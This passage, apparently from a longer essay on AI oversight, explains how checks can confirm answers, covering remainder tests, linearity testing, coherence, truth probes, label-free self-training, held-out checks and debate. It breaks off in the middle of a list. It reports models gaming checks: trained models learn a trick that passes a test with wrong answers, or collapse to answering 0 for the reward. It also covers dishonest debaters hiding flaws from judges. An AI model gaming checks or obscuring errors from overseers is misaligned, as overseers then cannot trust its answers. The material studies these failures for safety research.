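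A checker that tests all of these conditions is sound and complete, and it needs no certificate.

Sorting is a simple example. When a program sorts the list 5, 2, 9, 2, the output must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. Infinitely many lists, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, are in ascending order. Twelve arrangements contain the right items, including the unsorted input. Only 2, 2, 5, 9 meets both conditions.

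The exact wording of the conditions matters. If the checker only confirmed that the output has four items in ascending order and that each appears somewhere in the input, it would accept 2, 5, 5, 9.

### Enough remainders fix a product

A three-digit number times a two-digit number is below 100,000, since 999 · 99 = 98,901. The table shows remainder checks for two proposed answers to 347 · 86. The first is correct, and the second is the wrong answer that passed the checks modulo 9 and 11.

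| Divisor | 347 leaves | 86 leaves | The product should leave | 29,842 leaves | 24,892 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Any answer from 0 to 99,999 that passes all five checks is correct. Passing means that 7, 9, 11, 13 and 17 all divide the difference between the answer and the true product. No two of these divisors share a factor greater than 1, so their product, 153,153, also divides the difference. The answer and the true product are both in this range, so they differ by less than 100,000, and the difference must be 0. This follows from the *Chinese remainder theorem*.

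Without the check modulo 17, ten wrong answers in the range would pass. One is 38,851, which exceeds the correct answer, 29,842, by 7 · 9 · 11 · 13 = 9,009. The size limit is also necessary, because 29,842 + 153,153 = 182,995 passes all five checks.

### Testing a sample of the conditions

Some sets of conditions determine the answer but are far too large to check in full. Consider a program f that takes 100 bits and returns one bit. It is *linear* if it adds up a fixed selection of the input bits, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. If x + y means adding two inputs bit by bit in the same way, then f is linear exactly when

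f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for every pair of inputs. There are 2²⁰⁰ pairs, so a checker can test only a sample.

In 1993 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that a small sample can be enough. Their test picks x and y at random, runs f on x, y and x + y, and accepts if the equation holds. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, state the result for programs that return one bit:

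*If the test accepts f with probability at least 1 − ε, then some linear function agrees with f on at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs.*

The proof compares f with every linear function L. For each L, let c be the share of inputs where f agrees with L minus the share where it disagrees. O'Donnell and Tan derive that the squares of these numbers add up to 1 and that the test accepts with probability ½ + ½ · (the sum of their cubes). The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c times the sum of the squares, which equals the largest c. So if the test accepts with probability at least 1 − ε, the largest c is at least 1 − 2ε, and f agrees with that linear function on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs.

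For example, let f take two bits and return 1 only if both are 1. It agrees with three linear functions (always 0, the first bit, and the second bit) on three of the four inputs, and with the sum of the bits on one. The values of c are ½, ½, ½ and −½. Their squares add up to 1 and their cubes to ¼, so the test accepts with probability ⅝. By the theorem, some linear function agrees with f on at least ⅝ of inputs, and the best agreement is actually ¾.

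Suppose a program differs from every linear function on more than a fraction ε = 1% of inputs. Each random pair reveals the difference with probability above 1%, so the chance that 700 random pairs all fail to reveal it is below one in a thousand, regardless of input length. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) notes that any such test needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε, so the simple test uses essentially as few runs as possible.

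The constants change for other kinds of addition, such as addition modulo 9. Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006), in *Lecture 2*, give a general version: if a share δ < 2/9 of pairs fails, then f differs from some linear function on at most about δ/2 of inputs. An example by Don Coppersmith shows why the 2/9 limit matters. Let f map the numbers 0 to 8 to 0, 1, 8, 0, 1, 8, 0, 1, 8. The pair (1, 1) fails, because f(1) + f(1) = 2 but f(2) = 8. Pairs fail only if both numbers leave remainder 1 on division by 3 or both leave remainder 2, so exactly 2/9 of pairs fail. But no linear function agrees with f on more than three of the nine inputs, so a program can pass 78% of the checks and still be wrong on at least two-thirds of its inputs, whichever linear function it was meant to compute.

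More errors don't always cause more failures, either. The two-bit example differs from the nearest linear function on ¼ of inputs and fails on 37.5% of pairs. According to Goldreich's *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (2016), some functions that differ on about 5/16 of inputs fail on only about 35% of pairs.

### Correcting the remaining errors

Suppose f passes so many tests that we can be confident it agrees with a linear function g on 99% of inputs. A user who needs g(x) for a particular input x doesn't know whether x is among the other 1%. Running f on x again won't help, because f gives the same answer every time.

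Linearity offers a way around this. The user picks a random y and computes f(x + y) + f(y). If f agrees with g on both inputs, the result is

g(x + y) + g(y) = g(x) + g(y) + g(y) = g(x),

because adding the same bit twice gives 0. Since y is random, x + y is also equally likely to be any input, so each of the two values is wrong with probability at most 1%. The result is therefore right with probability at least 98%, even if f is wrong on x itself. Taking the majority of five attempts lowers the chance of error to below one in 10,000. *Self-correction*, as this method is called, turns a claim about most inputs into a reliable answer for any one of them.

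Self-correction recovers the value of g, but g may be the wrong function. O'Donnell and Tan point out that passing the test does not show which of the 2ⁿ linear functions on n bits is close to f. A program that always returns 0 passes for every pair. If the specification was "add up the first three bits", a program that adds only the first two passes every test, and self-correction returns its wrong answers. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (2014) therefore gives separate tests for "some linear function" and for one particular linear function.

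A few known answers remove the ambiguity. A linear function on 100 bits is determined by its values on the 100 inputs that contain a single 1, because every other input is a sum of these. A user who knows the correct answers on those inputs can check the self-corrected values of f against those answers.

### Which conditions can a checker sample?

Rubinfeld and Sudan (1996) made this idea precise in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing*. A set of conditions *characterises* a class of functions if the functions that satisfy all the conditions are exactly those in the class. The characterisation is *robust* if any function that violates only a small share of the conditions is close to one that violates none. If a function passes a random sample of the checks, that is then strong evidence that it agrees with some function in the class on most inputs.

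Not every characterisation is robust. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests*, sets an exercise in which sampling fails, and a small case shows the problem. Let f be a function on the numbers 0 to 100, with arithmetic modulo 101. It is a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, exactly when every three consecutive values satisfy

f(r) − 2f(r + 1) + f(r + 2) = 0.

Let f be 0 for the inputs 0 to 50 and 1 for the inputs 51 to 100. The condition fails only where the two halves meet, at r = 49 and 50, and at r = 99 and 100 because the numbers wrap around from 100 to 0. A random check passes 96% of the time, even though f differs from every straight line on at least 50 of the 101 inputs. Replacing 101 with a larger prime could make the share of failed checks as small as we like, but f would still be wrong on about half of its inputs.

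The remedy is to choose the spacing s at random too, and check f(r) − 2f(r + s) + f(r + 2s) = 0. The same function then fails about three-quarters of the checks, because three evenly spaced points all fall in the same half only about a quarter of the time. Goldreich proves that a similar check works for polynomials of any degree d below half the prime. If f differs from each such polynomial on at least a fraction δ of inputs, it fails at least a fraction ½ · min(δ, 1/(d + 2)²) of the checks.

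Both sets of conditions determine the same class of functions. Conditions on consecutive points compare a false value only with its neighbours, so two large regions can each be consistent and violate the conditions only where they meet. Conditions on randomly spaced points compare every value with others across the whole range.

### Working backwards through a game

In a game, the rules supply both the known answers and the conditions that link the others to them. Consider a heap of counters from which two players take turns to remove one or two. Whoever takes the last counter wins. A program labels every heap size as a win or a loss for the player about to move, and two conditions determine the labels:

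- The empty heap is a loss, because the opponent has just taken the last counter.
- Any other heap is a win if some move leaves the opponent with a loss, and otherwise it is a loss.

The second condition is the *minimax rule* for this game. If the labels for all heaps smaller than n are correct, the rule forces the label for n to be correct. Applying this repeatedly from the empty heap, an argument called *backward induction*, shows that every label is correct. Heaps of size 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on are losses, and the rest are wins.

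Checking a sample of positions gives no such guarantee. Suppose a table covers heaps of 0 to 1,000 counters, wrongly labels 9 as a win, and follows the rule everywhere else. The label for 9 breaks the rule because both moves from 9 leave the opponent with a winning heap. A player with 10 counters can leave 9 or 8, which the table labels as wins for the opponent, so it labels 10 as a loss. It then labels 13, 16, 19 and so on as losses instead of 12, 15, 18 and so on. As a result, 662 of the 1,001 labels are wrong, but only one position violates the rule. A checker that tests 100 randomly chosen positions has only about a 10% chance of finding it.

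The same reasoning applies to chess. Every game must end, because 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. A table that gave the right result for every finished game and obeyed the minimax rule everywhere else would therefore be correct for every position. But chess is estimated to have more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²⁷ years.

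The forced-move and recommended-move checks on Leela tested consequences of the minimax rule on a sample of positions. Even if Leela had passed all of them, this would not have put an upper bound on the number of positions it misjudged, because its ratings could have been consistent with one another across most of the game and still wrong because of a few violations of the rule elsewhere.

Rewriting the table in a robust form could make sampling effective. Probabilistically checkable proofs do something similar, and Goldreich notes that tests for low-degree polynomials have been key to constructing them. A prover would still have to know the true value of every chess position before writing the table in this form.

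### Coherent forecasts that contain no knowledge

Forecasts can satisfy every consistency condition and still be inaccurate. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of them. Bruno de Finetti proved that this is true exactly when nobody can make a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at those probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens.

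Either verdict has a certificate. The distribution proves that the forecasts are coherent, since a checker can add up its probabilities for each event. A Dutch book proves that they are not. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example in which a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations:

- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
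- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33%, which is 3.34 percentage points too low. A trader can buy a third of a one-dollar bet on each of the first two events and sell a third of a one-dollar bet on the last. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps a third of the 3.34-cent difference, or about 1.1 cents.

The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Here, raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third, each by about 1.1 percentage points, would make them coherent, and no smaller change would. Unlike a list of particular rules, this measure covers everything coherence requires of these forecasts.

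A forecaster can pass every coherence check without knowing anything about the events. It can list the possible worlds, treat each as equally likely, and answer every question with the share of worlds in which the event happens. With ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 worlds, and each event gets 50%, any two events together get 25%, and "A or B" gets 75%. These forecasts are coherent because they come from a probability distribution. Answering 50% to every question fails some of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, because "A and B" should get 25% if B has a 50% chance given A.

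A forecaster with a definite view of the world can also be coherent and wrong. Andrews and Sarkar mention one who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%.

Their experiment lets us calculate how well the forecaster who knows nothing would do. They asked 15 language models about the next-day returns of 100 stocks and dates. They divided the returns into four ranges, and the models forecast all 14 events that combine one, two or three of these ranges. The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

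A forecaster who gives each range 25% would offer no guaranteed profit, so it would be more coherent than any of the 15 models. Its Brier score would be 3/14, or 0.214, whatever the stocks did, which is almost as bad as the least accurate model's score. The correlation therefore describes how these models happen to differ and does not follow from coherence itself.

Coherence can also improve without any new information. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single query, its contradictions shrank to roughly the size that rounding would cause. To remove the contradictions, a model only has to choose four probabilities that add up to 1 and compute the other answers from them.

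Coherence conditions determine the answer when logic alone settles the question. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is necessarily 18, so a fully coherent forecaster must give 18 a probability of 100%. But the checker could enforce this only if it already had the answer. Questions about the future have several logically possible answers, and we can find out which is correct only by observing what happens.

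### Searching for a wrong answer that passes

You can test whether a set of conditions determines the answer by looking for a wrong answer that satisfies all of them. It helps to start with trivial candidates, such as an empty list, the unchanged input, the same value for every question, or the right answer doubled.

Suppose a program reports the shortest distance from town A to every other town on a road map, and we propose two conditions:

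1. The distance to A is 0.
2. If a road of length w joins U and V, the distance to V is at most the distance to U plus w.

Correct distances satisfy both, but so does a report that every town is at distance 0. This wrong answer suggests what is missing, because no route to the other towns has length 0. We can add a third condition:

3. Every town V other than A has a road from some town U such that the distance to V equals the distance to U plus the length of that road.

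The report of all zeros now fails if every road has a positive length. But a different wrong answer can pass if the map includes a ferry of length 0 between D and E. Suppose C is 3 km from A, and the only road to either town is a 4 km road from C to D. Both D and E are then 7 km from A, but a program could report 2 km for each. Each reported distance would meet the third condition because of the other.

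If every road has a positive length, only the correct distances satisfy all three conditions. The first two conditions ensure that no reported distance is too large, as we can see by adding up the roads along a shortest route. The third lets us start at any town and keep stepping back to a town with a smaller reported distance until we reach A. These steps trace a real route whose length equals the reported distance, so no reported distance is too small.

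## What happens when models are trained to satisfy necessary conditions?

Training a model to pass a check tends to raise the check's miss rate, because the training rewards wrong answers that pass as much as right ones.

Suppose a model has three ways to multiply numbers, and its trainer checks the products by casting out nines:

- *Careful work* gives the right product 80% of the time.
- *Guesses* are always wrong.
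- *The trick* is to estimate the size of the product and adjust the last digits until the remainder is right. For 347 · 86 it could give 30,004, which leaves remainder 7, as the right answer does. Answers from the trick always pass and are always wrong.

A guess passes the check one time in nine, and so does a mistake in careful work. After each round, the trainer discards the answers that failed and trains the model to use each method as often as it occurs among the answers that passed.

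| Rounds | Careful work | Guesses | Trick | Right answers | Answers that pass | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 8% | 19% | 12% |
| 1 | 43% | 52% | 5% | 34% | 46% | 18% |
| 3 | 83% | 2% | 15% | 67% | 84% | 51% |
| 10 | 59% | 0% | 41% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| 20 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 13% | 97% | 97% |

Training first removes the guesses, which rarely pass, so accuracy rises. But careful work passes only 82% of the time, and the trick passes more often, so the trick gradually replaces careful work and accuracy starts to fall. The pass rate rises throughout, so a trainer who watched only the pass rate would not notice the fall.

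If careful work were always right, the trick could not displace it. Accuracy would level off at 91%, and all the remaining wrong answers would pass the check. The example also assumes that careful work does not improve, though real training can improve it.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to use consistency as a training signal. They wanted to identify a language model's knowledge, even when its answers are false, without using any correct answers. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), leaves the model unchanged and trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

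They write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for both texts. From each they subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe cannot simply detect the ending. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

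(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term checks negation and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence. This table shows how five rules would score on the questions "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 9 prime?"

| Rule | p⁺ and p⁻ for 7 | p⁺ and p⁻ for 9 | Negation term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always one half | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 | ¼ |
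| Neither answer is true | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of the truth | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could get a perfect score by assigning every text a probability of one half. The confidence term alone would not work either, because a probe could satisfy it by calling every text false. With both terms, a probe that answers "yes" to every question still scores as well as one that answers truthfully. Subtracting the averages makes the always-"yes" rule harder to learn, but does not change its score.

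A set of answers that are all the opposite of the truth also scores perfectly, so the method does not determine which of its two groups of answers means "yes". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set. They also describe a way to choose without labels.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers when adjusted so that both possible answers were equally common. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude one model whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

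CCS also stayed accurate when the models' own answers got worse. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, which reduced the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations still contained information about the right answers that its output no longer reflected.

### Other features that pass the same test

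Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can perfectly satisfy the conditions used by Burns and colleagues, who had argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy them.

To prove this, let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question contains a comma. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The negation term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the confidence term is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0.

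They prove a similar result for imperfect probes. The result holds because exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ for any set of questions reverses the answers to those questions but leaves both terms unchanged.

These results show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them, or even that a probe as simple as the one in CCS can represent them. In one experiment to test this, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt about a film review. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance. In many runs, CCS instead learned to tell the two words apart, with 100% accuracy.

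In a more realistic test, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may not represent her beliefs and could just detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

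In another test, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text in question, but showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave the same wrong answers as Alice about companies while doing well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods were mostly accurate on both.

One of those methods, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the negation rule. Its predictions were similar to those of CCS, which suggests that the rule contributed little to the original results. CCS seems to find whatever feature is most prominent, which in many ordinary datasets happens to be the right answer.

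Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency rules to exclude crude distractions like "Banana", but not other people's beliefs. Burns had suggested that a model has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, each of which can be about as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a partial fix that sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to remove distracting features.

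### Rewarding agreement with the majority

More recent methods use consistency to train the language model itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. They rewarded every solution that reached the most common final answer, without checking whether that answer was right.

This method worked surprisingly well at first, and at its peak it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems that were not in the training data. With two of the three training sets, it matched the best results of training on correct answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached 75% of the final accuracy achieved by training on correct answers.

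On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree with the majority.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two responses to science questions that earned the full reward. In one, a model asked to prepare a sugar solution correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

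*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains both the early gains and part of the later decline. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 2 and that answer starts with a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The odds become 4 to 3, then 8 to 3, and the probability rises to 57%, then 73%. As long as the same answer remains the most common, its probability approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong.

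Accuracy therefore rises on problems where the model's most common answer is right but many attempts are wrong, and falls where the most common answer is wrong. To see this on single problems, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

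Training on one problem can also affect others, sometimes for the better. A model trained on six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong learned to solve two problems outside the training set.

He and colleagues compared five rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement, and tried many settings for each. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, though in different ways. One reward led to very short answers and two others to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They did most of this work on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the timing could differ for larger models.

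*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to the way training on one problem changes the answers to others. Becoming more certain about each problem does not explain why a model would give the same answer to all of them. Removing a direction of change that the problems shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The effect was stronger with more training problems, which fits the finding by Shafayat and colleagues that training on just the 30 problems of one test caused no collapse.

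Wrong majority answers are a large part of the reason training becomes unstable. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable when the researchers removed these answers. They needed the correct answers to do this, so the experiment identifies a cause of the instability but doesn't provide a fix for superhuman tasks.

Shafayat and colleagues found two ways to stabilize training without correct answers. They trained on fixed majority answers from the original model, which made training much more stable. They also trained on only the third of DAPO where the model's answers were most consistent. This prevented the collapse for three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of training on the full set with correct answers. But neither method identifies which majority answers are wrong.

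It is unclear how widely the gains apply. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled under what conditions training without labels succeeds, and notes that gains can also arise because the test problems were in a model's earlier training data.

### Internal coherence maximisation

The most encouraging results come from a method that adds a much richer condition than agreement or negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole set of claims as true or false, then train it on those labels. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), searches for labels with a high score:

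α · (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is a sum of log probabilities, weighted by the constant α. Consider the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", together with their reverses. If the model is given the labels true for the first claim and false for its reverse, it can infer that the labels measure harmlessness and predict the other two labels.

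The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly labels or relabels one claim, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. The contradiction rule excludes this, because a claim and its reverse cannot both be true. Without this rule, the search almost always ended with identical labels when the task was to choose the better of two assistant responses, but it rarely did so in a test of common misconceptions.

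| Task | ICM | Training on correct labels | Training on human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

The last task is especially relevant to an overseer because human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. ICM therefore drew out an ability that their labels could not have taught the model.

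Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from another model that Anthropic had trained to rate responses, so they are less direct evidence than the accuracies in the table.

They designed one task to defeat ICM, asking which of two poems was better but defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem did not favor mentions of the sun. They conclude that ICM cannot elicit a concept unless it is already *salient*, or prominent, in the model, and that people must still check whether the model interprets a concept as intended.

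*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the successes. Many sets of labels are logically consistent, and methods like ICM favour those to which the model assigns the highest probability after its initial training on text. According to the paper, that training is the best available guide to which answers are likely. On this account, logical consistency only narrows the choice, and the initial training must favour the true answers over the other consistent sets.

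Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this preference can fail even on ordinary-looking data. They tested CCS and several other methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem. Changing the tense of a solution lowered accuracy by less than two points for most of them.

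A second test used political statements from a fact-checking website. With prompts about whether a statement was factually correct, all but one type of method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Questions of political values have no factual answer, but many methods answered them about as confidently as mathematics questions.

Not all the results were bad. CCS did at least as well when all its training examples were wrong solutions as when half were right, but it did worse when all were right. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or any method that retrains the model, so ICM's high scores may be more robust than those of the methods they tried.

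### What held-out checks add

A *held-out* check is one that is not used in training. In the multiplication example, training on casting out nines rewards wrong answers that have the right remainder modulo 9, but it doesn't make them more likely to have the right remainder modulo 11. The trick's answer of 30,004 has a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, but the correct remainder is 10, so a held-out check modulo 11 rejects it.

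After 20 rounds, an answer that passes casting out nines has a 14% chance of being right. If the wrong answers that pass are spread evenly over the remainders modulo 11, an answer that also passes a check modulo 11 has a 64% chance of being right.

This advantage disappears once the second check influences which answers or models are kept. A trainer who rewards passing both checks will favour a trick that satisfies both, such as answering 30,040. A trainer who keeps discarding models until one passes the second check is also selecting for passing it, even if the check is never used as a reward. A held-out check is therefore most informative the first time someone uses it.

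Held-out questions with known answers give stronger evidence because they measure accuracy directly. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and found that stopping training when accuracy on those problems peaked kept the model near its best on other tests too. If a model answers all 300 of a set of randomly chosen questions correctly, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions from the same source is below 1%.

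Held-out questions with known answers are not a sample of the questions that nobody can answer. Suppose one model gives true answers and another gives the answers that a well-informed person would believe. They agree on every question where that person is right, so accurate labels on those questions cannot distinguish them. They differ where the person is wrong, but there the person would label the second model's answers correct. More held-out questions of the same kind would not help, and both models could pass every consistency check.

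Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind could go undetected. Their example is an unsupervised method used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody would have labelled examples to test the method on, so its faults might not be discovered until it failed catastrophically.

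## What can an overseer do when no certificate exists?

An overseer who cannot get a certificate for an answer may still be able to certify a weaker claim or parts of the answer. The overseer can also have a second AI system look for flaws in the answer, judge the original system by how its earlier answers turned out, or collect evidence from checkers that sometimes make mistakes.

### Certifying a weaker claim

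Suppose an AI system proposes a delivery route 100 km long, and nobody can prove that it is the shortest. If someone can prove that every route is at least 97 km long, the proposed route is at most 3 km (3/97, or 3.1%) longer than the shortest one, even if nobody finds the shortest one.

Together, the route and the proof of the bound certify that the route is within 3.1% of the best. That is often enough to make a decision. If each kilometre costs the company $2 a day, the best route would save at most $6 a day, which may be less than the cost of further searching.

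Such bounds often come from duality, as in the linear program. A valid bound can still be weak, so a large gap between an answer and its bound can result from a bad answer or just a bad bound. In the example of six cities in two clusters, the shortest round trip is 24 km. Every round trip has two legs at each city, and each city's two shortest legs add up to 2 km, which makes 12 km for six cities. Every leg touches two cities, so we halve this and get a lower bound of 6 km. This bound proves only that the 24 km route is at most four times as long as the shortest one, although it is in fact the shortest.

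An overseer can also weaken a claim that has no numbers in it. "This program meets our customers' needs" has no precise specification, but "this program never deletes a customer's file" does, and it may be provable. The proof would not show that the program's invoices are correct, so the overseer first has to work out which weaker claim would be enough for the decision.

### Certifying part of an answer

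Many answers combine claims that a program can check with claims that it can't. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. Anyone can rerun the agent's code to confirm that the tables in its paper follow from the data. But rerunning the code doesn't show that the agent's statistical assumptions are justified, or that it didn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and pick the most surprising one.

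To partly certify such an answer, the overseer needs a list of the claims it rests on, certificates for some of them, and a proof that all the claims together imply the answer. The chance that the answer is wrong is then at most the sum of the chances that each uncertified claim is wrong. Suppose an answer follows from ten claims. Eight have certificates, and the overseer is 95% sure of the ninth and 90% sure of the tenth. The answer can be wrong only if at least one of those two claims is wrong, so the chance of an error is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, whether or not the two claims are independent.

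The share of claims that have certificates is not informative in itself. A business plan could have certificates for 49 of its 50 claims and still fail because the remaining claim, that prices will keep rising, is false.

The method also fails if the list leaves out an assumption. Trying to prove formally that the claims imply the answer would expose the omission, because the proof could not be completed without the missing assumption. In an informal argument, such as the social science paper, the omission may go unnoticed.

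### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human. The systems take turns making short statements, and the human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

Suppose a system claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $512,300, when the real total is $512,000. A second system, the critic, disputes this. The first system must then give a total for each half of the invoices, and the two totals have to add up to $512,300. At least one of them must therefore be wrong, and the critic picks a wrong one to split again. After ten rounds of halving, a single invoice is left, and the judge can settle the dispute by reading only that invoice and comparing it with the first system's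 figure.

If the original total is right, the first system can give the right figure in every round, so the critic has no error to pick.

The saving grows with the size of the problem. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), if a circuit of logic gates can compute the answer, the number of bits the judge must read from the debate grows at most logarithmically with the number of gates. This bound does not cover the debaters' work.

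The invoice debate works because the judge can read an invoice correctly and a wrong total always has a wrong half. The critic must also know which half is wrong.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated-arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020). In debates between people with human judges, they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

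Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A primality test shows that it is composite, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself, because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which was false could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times.

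Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these were much harder to tell from honest ones.

A debater can support an answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then support that claim in the same way. After many steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected plausible false claims that support the answer.

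A judge can't easily tell a long argument with a single wrong step from a correct one because, as with an ordinary proof, a few random spot checks will probably miss the error. A dishonest critic can also exploit this by insisting that a correct argument must have a flaw somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

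### Protocols that limit obfuscation

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to this problem. One is *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a realistic amount of computation. But for a piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a version of the argument that a human can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system could judge is short.

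*Prover-estimator debate* does not require the whole argument. It works as follows:

1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
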